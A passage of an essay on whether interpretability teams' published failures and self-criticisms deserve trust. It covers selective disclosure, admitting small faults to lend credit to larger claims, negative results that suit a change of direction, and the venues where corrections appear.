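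Readers can't judge a laboratory by the number of failures it publishes, because others may go unpublished. A laboratory that publishes ten may have more failures than one that publishes none, or it may only be more open. Companies also probably don't withhold failures at random. A company has more reason to hold back a failure that affects a product, or the safety case for one, than a failure in a research method it has already replaced, so the published failures may be the ones less damaging to the company. Teams could reduce the problem by reporting how often a method works as well as where it fails, as Anthropic did for circuit tracing.

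### Admissions that lend credit to other claims

A team could also admit small faults to win trust for a large claim. The studies of reputation suggest this would work, since people rated self-critical researchers as more ethical and more trustworthy in general. The Supreme Court described the same danger in *Williamson*.

Readers can follow the Court and consider each claim separately. Cammarata's admission that nothing reads the combination of dog neurons is good evidence about that circuit, but it doesn't support the claim that about 90% of the neuron functions in a modern language model are clean, which has to rest on his audit. Likewise, the experiment in which researchers swapped Texas for California supports Anthropic's explanation of the Dallas example, but Anthropic's long account of what circuit tracing misses does not.

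The suspicion also fits some cases badly. A team that wanted to win trust at little risk would admit something trivial and publicize it. Anthropic left its one-in-four estimate out of the announcement for the general public, which would be an odd choice if it wanted to win the public's trust. The estimate might still have impressed other researchers, who were more likely to read the paper.

### Results that suit a decision

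Teams sometimes want to change direction anyway, because a field has become crowded, a new problem looks more urgent or people have lost interest. A negative result then gives them a respectable reason to do so. This is the most serious of the three doubts, because the whole argument assumes that publishing a negative result hurts the team, and in this case it doesn't. In the invented example, this doubt reduced the strength of the evidence by a factor of ten.

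A negative report is less credible when the team had other reasons to change direction. The clearest example is Anthropic's change of agenda in December 2026, which had several other good reasons behind it. Anthropic's remark that a complete account of a model had proven difficult is plausible, but it was convenient and Anthropic presented no test to support it.

DeepMind's decision about SAEs is harder to dismiss as an excuse to change course. Smith and colleagues wrote that their own results alone would not have changed their direction, which people looking for an excuse would be unlikely to say. Most of the team had helped to build the SAEs that did worse in the comparison. A motive can affect how hard a team tries and what it publishes, but not the result when someone else runs the same comparison on a public model. The Stanford researchers who tested steering had no stake in DeepMind's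 research agenda.

### Where researchers can publish self-criticism

In the survey by Rohrer and colleagues, 25% of those who had kept a loss of confidence private said they lacked a suitable place to announce it. Machine learning has had several such places. ML Retrospectives, a website started in 2019, invited researchers to write about the flaws in their own earlier papers, and its organisers also held workshops at major conferences. Two workshop series for negative results started in 2020, one called "I Can't Believe It's Not Better" and the other on language processing.

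Interpretability teams seem to have made little use of these venues. None of the disclosures in the table first appeared in one. Most appeared on the teams' own websites or on online forums, often in informal series such as Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*. Smith and colleagues explained that their results were not a good fit for a paper but might still be useful to others. They could publish quickly on a forum, and critics could answer in public within days, but no independent reviewer checks the work before it is posted.

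Where a correction is published also affects who sees it. The scientists in the survey who had gone public mostly did so in later papers, in conference talks or on social media, where readers of the original article might not see them. Some journals make corrections easier to find. When the psychologist Julia Strand discovered that a timing error in a computer program had produced her main result, the journal published a corrected article and linked the original to it.

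Websites make this even easier because authors can edit their own pages, as Kantamneni and Engels did with their favourable post on SAE probes. But authors have to remember to do it. Anyone who finds Anthropic's unmarked February 2024 entry on the sparsity penalty first will still read that the penalty doesn't work.
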